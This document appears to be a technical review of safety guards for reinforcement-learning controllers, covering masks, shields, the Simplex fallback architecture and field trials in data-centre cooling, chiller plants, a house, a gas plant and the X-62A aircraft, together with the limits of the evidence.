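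*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable for distributed systems. Researchers have still built central and decentralised shields for particular systems. A central shield can coordinate all the agents but needs a very large model. Decentralised shields are smaller but need rules about what each agent may assume about the others.

Interaction with other agents harms written rules and formal shields equally when they make the same assumptions. A learned shield can infer from data how nearby agents usually behave, but that behaviour may change, and it can change continually if those agents are also learning.

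### Checks that go missing in operation

A controller trained with a mask may run without it because of a configuration mistake, or because the real machine lacks information that was available in the simulator. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The best controller trained only with a mask earned an average return of 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. Two other network designs also fell to −0.9.

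A controller trained without a mask from the start earned 43.9, so the game was playable without one. Zabounidis and colleagues' remedy, described earlier, also trained the network to predict valid actions. A masked controller trained this way earned 43.2 using its own predictions.

The earlier strategy-game experiment had a milder result. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, removing the mask lowered the return from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the largest, where the controller tried to command a nonexistent unit about 150 times in a game of 200 steps.

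The opposite mistake is to add a filter only after training, which hurt performance in the earlier cruise-control experiment. *Safety Filtering While Training* explains that the filter changes how the controller interacts with its environment, so the controller operates a system it never trained on.

The same filter can behave differently on another computer. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for a nearby safe action in a fixed number of steps and uses a fallback controller if it finds none. If engineers reduced the number of steps to suit a slower onboard computer, the fallback could take over more often than it did in training.

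Other integration errors affect a check that is running. If a rule is written for speeds in kilometres per hour but receives 20 m/s as the number 20, it calculates a stopping distance of 3 metres instead of 40. The order of the components also matters. Suppose a safety filter commands braking at 5 m/s², but a comfort filter after it limits changes in the braking rate to 2 m/s² per step. A car that was coasting will then brake at only 2 m/s² in the first step.

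Engineers can guard against these errors by placing the safety filter last, shipping it with the controller, and testing at every startup that it blocks a known forbidden action. If the test fails, the machine should not start, so the test can also cause downtime. Missing checks harm written rules, formal shields and learned shields equally. Learned shields have another weak point, because updating the image-processing network can change the critic's inputs even if nobody has changed the critic.

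### Guards that are too cautious

The remedies for wrong models, poor sensors and delays all tend to block more actions. Zhong and colleagues measured both collisions and lost work in their simulations:

| Configuration | Task completed | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% |
| Rule that checks for a collision in the next step | 53% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
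| Full check, including stopping distance | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% |
| Full check with learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% |

The full check prevented far more collisions than the one-step rule, but the robot got stuck more often. With the check just as strict, a learned ranking helped the robot choose better among the allowed movements, which nearly halved the share of episodes in which it got stuck.

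A cautious shield with poor information can stop the system completely. Scarbro and Mangal tested shields on a robot that had to avoid hitting obstacles and running out of fuel but could not directly observe how close it was to either. With a shield that considered a sample of possible error rates, the robot never failed, because it got stuck in every run. With a simpler shield that used only the current observation and a looser threshold, it completed about 97 percent of runs and failed in about 3 percent. Which shield is better depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether the robot can stop safely.

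Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating a state with no allowed action as an early warning. The system could take another reading, stop or call a person. This plan is reasonable for a robot on an empty taxiway, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

Excessive caution can also cause harm if operators switch the guard off to get their work done. Suppose collisions occur in 4 percent of episodes when the full check in the table is on and 18 percent when it is off. If operators switch it off half the time, the average is 11 percent, the same as for the one-step rule when it is always on. If they switch the full check off more often than that, it results in more collisions than the one-step rule.

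Rules, masks and shields can all be too cautious, and a learned shield cannot correct this by itself because it gets no new data on the actions it blocks. Engineers can find such mistakes before operators start bypassing the restrictions by reviewing blocked actions as carefully as collisions and testing the doubtful ones in a simulator.

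## What has happened when rules have guarded controllers in working plants?

Learned controllers have run the cooling of data centres and commercial buildings, the heating of a house, part of a gas plant and a fighter aircraft. The published accounts report no serious accident. Most of these controllers worked within hand-written limits, and a conventional controller or a pilot could usually take over. Temperatures and flows sometimes went outside their limits, and many of the recorded problems came from conflicting limits, faulty sensors and failed connections.

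### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google introduced a learned system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out by hand, which they found too laborious. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sent the best permitted action to the data centre.

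The cloud software checked each action against safety constraints that the operators had written. It also discarded actions if it had little confidence in its predictions about them. The data centre's own control system then checked each remaining action against its local constraints before carrying it out. The local check can catch an error in the cloud software, but neither set of constraints protects against a hazard missing from both.

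If the system broke a constraint, it switched automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also return the plant to its conventional rules at any time. Google kept the permitted range of settings narrow at first, although this reduced the savings.

The energy saving, measured against the plants' historical performance, grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the checks rejected an action or how often the plants returned to conventional control, so readers cannot tell from their account how much the checks contributed to safety.

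### Written limits in two chiller plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives far more detail about a trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building-management systems. One site was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both, a chiller plant supplied cold water to cool the air.

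The algorithm in the Trane trial resembled the one in Google's data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the trial as reinforcement learning but not the data-centre system, which may have used conventional predictive control. This matters little for the guards, because a limit on a setpoint works the same way however the software chose it.

Every five minutes, the controller had to choose 12 values. Seven were adjustable quantities, such as the temperature setpoint of each chiller, and five were numbers of machines to run. The team and the facility managers wrote two kinds of limits:

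| | Limits on actions | Limits on sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 59 | 24 |
| Example | Chiller setpoint at most 42°F | Water temperature at most 45°F over the next 15 minutes |
| How the software checks them | Compares the action with the limit | Predicts the reading and compares it with the limit |
| What it can guarantee | The controller never recommends a forbidden action | Nothing if the prediction is wrong |

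The limits on actions were an ordinary written mask. The limits on readings were also written, but the software needed a learned model to apply them, because temperatures and flows depend on the weather and the demand for cooling as well as on the controller's actions.

Ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest value of each reading that had a limit. When checking an upper limit, the software added the standard deviation of their predictions to the average as a safety margin. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the total is 44.9°F and the software keeps the action on the list. If it is 0.6°F, the total is 45.2°F and the software discards the action. This margin helps only when the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

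The controller also had to choose among many possible actions within a minute. Even with only four values for each adjustable quantity, the 12 choices give about 7 million combinations. The software built up each combination one choice at a time and dropped it as soon as it broke a limit, which left about 100,000. It then removed those with bad predicted readings and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. In 5 percent of decisions, it tried another promising action from the same filtered list to gather data.

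### Corrections, violations and savings

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal a fault in the prediction networks. Their first training data came from the conventional controller, which rarely varied many of its settings, so the networks learned to predict from the state of the plant and often ignored the proposed action. Such a network predicts nearly the same temperature for every action, so it cannot separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

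Luo and colleagues wrote tests that changed one action at a time and compared the resulting change in the prediction with what engineers expected. They then selected the networks' inputs by hand and trained the networks only on data from when a learned controller was operating. These data had to come from the plant because the team had no accurate simulator.

Hand-written rules also decided how many chillers to run, instead of the learned model. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, to limit wear. Before switching one off, the controller would have had to know whether the others could meet demand for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

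The written limits needed corrections too. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. At some control steps the limits allowed no action, as in the earlier hot-water tank example. At other times, the conventional controller took an action that the learned controller preferred but was not allowed to take. The team worked with Trane to find the limits responsible and relax them.

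The learned controller met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller it replaced. Both controllers broke some limits, including some that had been set too tight for either to meet. The team had accepted from the start that small violations could occur.

Sensor errors also complicated the limits. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The 45°F limit applied to the main pipe, so the controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. This saved energy safely if the main pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor read 2°F too low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed, and the software could not have detected this. The team also found sensors stuck at one value and sensors that used different units from the limits.

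The conventional controller ran by default until an operator turned on learned control. The building-management system could still change an unsafe action. Control returned automatically to the conventional system if a violation exceeded a set tolerance or no action was available. Both the research team and Trane could also end learned control by hand.

The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, although engineers had tuned the conventional controller before the trial. It saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was running near its maximum capacity, which left little to optimise.

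### The Simplex architecture

The return to conventional control in these plants resembles the Simplex architecture, a standard design for using an unverified controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

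The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a server hall must stay below 32°C, its temperature can rise by at most 0.5°C a minute, and the safe controller needs up to four minutes to stop a rise. The hall can warm by 2°C after the switch, so the monitor must switch before the hall reaches 30°C. If the monitor checks only every five minutes, the hall can warm by another 2.5°C between checks, so the threshold falls to 27.5°C.

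The safe controller's recovery region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. This region is control invariant, but it can be smaller than the recoverable set because it depends on one particular controller. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) explains that many versions of Simplex derive the region from a Lyapunov function, a measure that the safe controller keeps from rising. Regions derived this way can be too small, and later versions use reachability analysis to enlarge them. The paper's own design leaves the unverified controller in charge of the task but replaces individual commands that carry too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state.

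The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the switch once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor in the server hall returned control at 27.4°C, the two controllers could keep alternating, so the threshold for returning control should be lower than the one for taking it away.

With this approach, as with a shield, engineers do not have to verify the learned controller itself. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes versions of it for neural networks and for groups of agents. The group version is much harder to verify, because the agents' separate guarantees also have to hold when they interact.

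### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers use the Simplex pattern, which they call runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026) cites applications in aircraft flight control and autonomous spacecraft. Testing and verification before a flight remain necessary, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that they cannot guarantee that a learned system will behave only as engineers anticipated. A runtime monitor can respond to behaviour the tests missed.

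The best-known flights with learned controllers used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency that led the programme, reported that the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. A safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary. The controllers had practised in billions of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

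The team later flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to head-on attacks. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The changes included safety algorithms for the learned pilot, and Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. Such rapid changes let engineers correct faults sooner, but each change can invalidate earlier tests.

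Written rules also determined when a fight had to stop. *Autonomy for the World*, from Shield AI, a company that supplied learned controllers, mentions "knock-it-off" criteria such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. The limit has to leave enough height to recover from a dive. It is easy to check, but it does nothing to prevent a collision with the other aircraft.

According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. These are encouraging results from a demanding test, but a safety pilot would have had little time to correct a late mistake. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

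### Other data centres, a house and a gas plant

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China during 2024 (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms. The operator first let it control 4 units in each room, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. It improved the cooling units' energy efficiency by 14 to 21 percent, and the researchers observed no violations of the temperature limits.

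They describe no mask or runtime check on the controller's commands. A penalty in the training reward discouraged high temperatures. It was almost zero well below the limit and, before weighting, grew by about one unit per degree above it. The software also averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. The absence of violations is therefore evidence for careful training and a gradual introduction, but not evidence for or against written masks.

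The same study shows why the gradual introduction mattered. Zhan and colleagues tested other methods in a small room with 22 servers because no violations were allowed in the commercial data centre. Two of the other learned controllers repeatedly exceeded the temperature limit there, but the team's own controller did not in six-hour tests at three server loads.

Meta has used a learned controller to set the airflow in one of its data-centre regions since 2021. It trained the controller in a physics-based simulator that included conditions missing from the historical data. The conventional building-management system still handled temperature and humidity. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within the permitted range, fan energy fell by 20 percent, and water use fell by 4 percent.

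Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, let a learned controller adjust the thermostat of a heat pump in an occupied Indiana house for a month. The controller saved 20.9 percent of the heating energy (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3 percent), but the occupants reported discomfort three times, once while it was adapting to the house and twice midway through the trial. A conventional predictive controller saved 18.1 percent and kept the house acceptably comfortable.

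A cool house is a minor harm, but the trial shows that a thermostat can carry out every command correctly even when the commands are bad. Mulayim and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in a commercial building, where controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms, so a fallback has to cover a lost connection as well as a dangerous command.

Yokogawa (2025), an industrial automation company, announced in October that several reinforcement-learning agents were controlling the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the system's safety functions would stay in place. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs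 the acid gas, and about 5 percent less electricity. The announcement mentions no safety incidents, but the detailed evaluation was still under way.

These deployments are still rare. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as at an early stage, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms.

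### A fitted thermal model in a simulated data centre

In simulation, researchers can count violations that no operator would accept in a real plant. In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated a server hall that had to stay at or below 32°C. They first trained a learned controller to imitate a conventional one. During further training, a thermal model predicted the result of each action, and the software replaced any unsafe action with the nearest one that would keep the hall within the limit.

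The model follows from the conservation of energy. In simplified form,

hall temperature = supply air temperature + c · (heat from the servers / airflow),

where c is a constant estimated from past operation. Suppose the supply air is at 20°C and the hall is at 30°C, so the servers add 10°C. If the controller proposes halving the airflow, the servers will add 20°C and the hall will reach 40°C. To stay at 32°C they may add only 12°C, so the airflow must be at least 10/12, or 83 percent, of its present value.

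People wrote the form of this equation, and only the constant came from data. The equation can therefore predict overheating even if the hall has never overheated. A neural network without this physics built in needed examples of unsafe temperatures, which a well-run data centre does not have. The networks in the Trane trial had a similar difficulty with settings that the conventional controller had rarely used.

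The method had 94.5 to 99 percent fewer violations than reward shaping, which only penalizes unsafe temperatures, so 10 to 55 violations would remain for every 1,000 under reward shaping. In tests with a simple pattern of server load, it also used 22.7 to 26.6 percent less total power than conventional control. The model's derivation assumes that the hall settles before the next decision and has the same temperature throughout. Wang and colleagues relaxed the first assumption in their simulations but kept the second, which they expect operators to meet by spreading the computing work suitably among the servers. A real hall can still have hot spots that an average temperature doesn't show.

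They prefer their method to Simplex, which they say reacts only after the system has entered an unsafe state. This objection applies to a monitor that waits for a violation, but not to one that switches at the edge of a correctly computed recovery region, such as the monitor with the 27.5°C threshold. Their other objection, that frequent switching can slow learning, applies to both designs.

### How much the field record can show

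The field trials were short compared with the time between serious failures. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, a controller that runs for 2,000 hours without one could still have a rate of up to about 13 a year, at 95 percent confidence. In the Trane trial, the learned controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months, about 90 days in total across the two sites. A hazard that arises once a year at each site would have had only a 22 percent chance of appearing in that time. The trial also ran mostly between the hot and cold seasons, so it provided less evidence about the hottest days, when a plant has the least spare cooling capacity.

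None of the trials compared the same controller with and without its guard. Luo and colleagues could not test their safeguards separately, because the weather and the equipment kept changing and the trials were too short. A plant may have stayed safe because the limits blocked dangerous actions, because the controller never proposed any, or because operators stepped in. To tell these apart, companies would have to publish how often each check blocked an action, how often the fallback took over and why.

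Operators on site were part of the protection. In a cooling plant, they often have minutes to notice a fault and return to conventional control, and the conventional controller has usually run the same plant for years. When two cars or aircraft are close together, there are seconds at most to react. Success in cooling is therefore weak evidence that rules would be enough to protect a fast system, or the same plant with nobody watching it.

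The accounts also come mainly from the organisations that built or operated the controllers, and these have less reason to publicise a failed trial. The reported energy savings may be too high, a problem described in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026). Zhan and colleagues tested one possible cause by checking whether savings in the server rooms had made the chilled-water system work harder, and found no noticeable effect.
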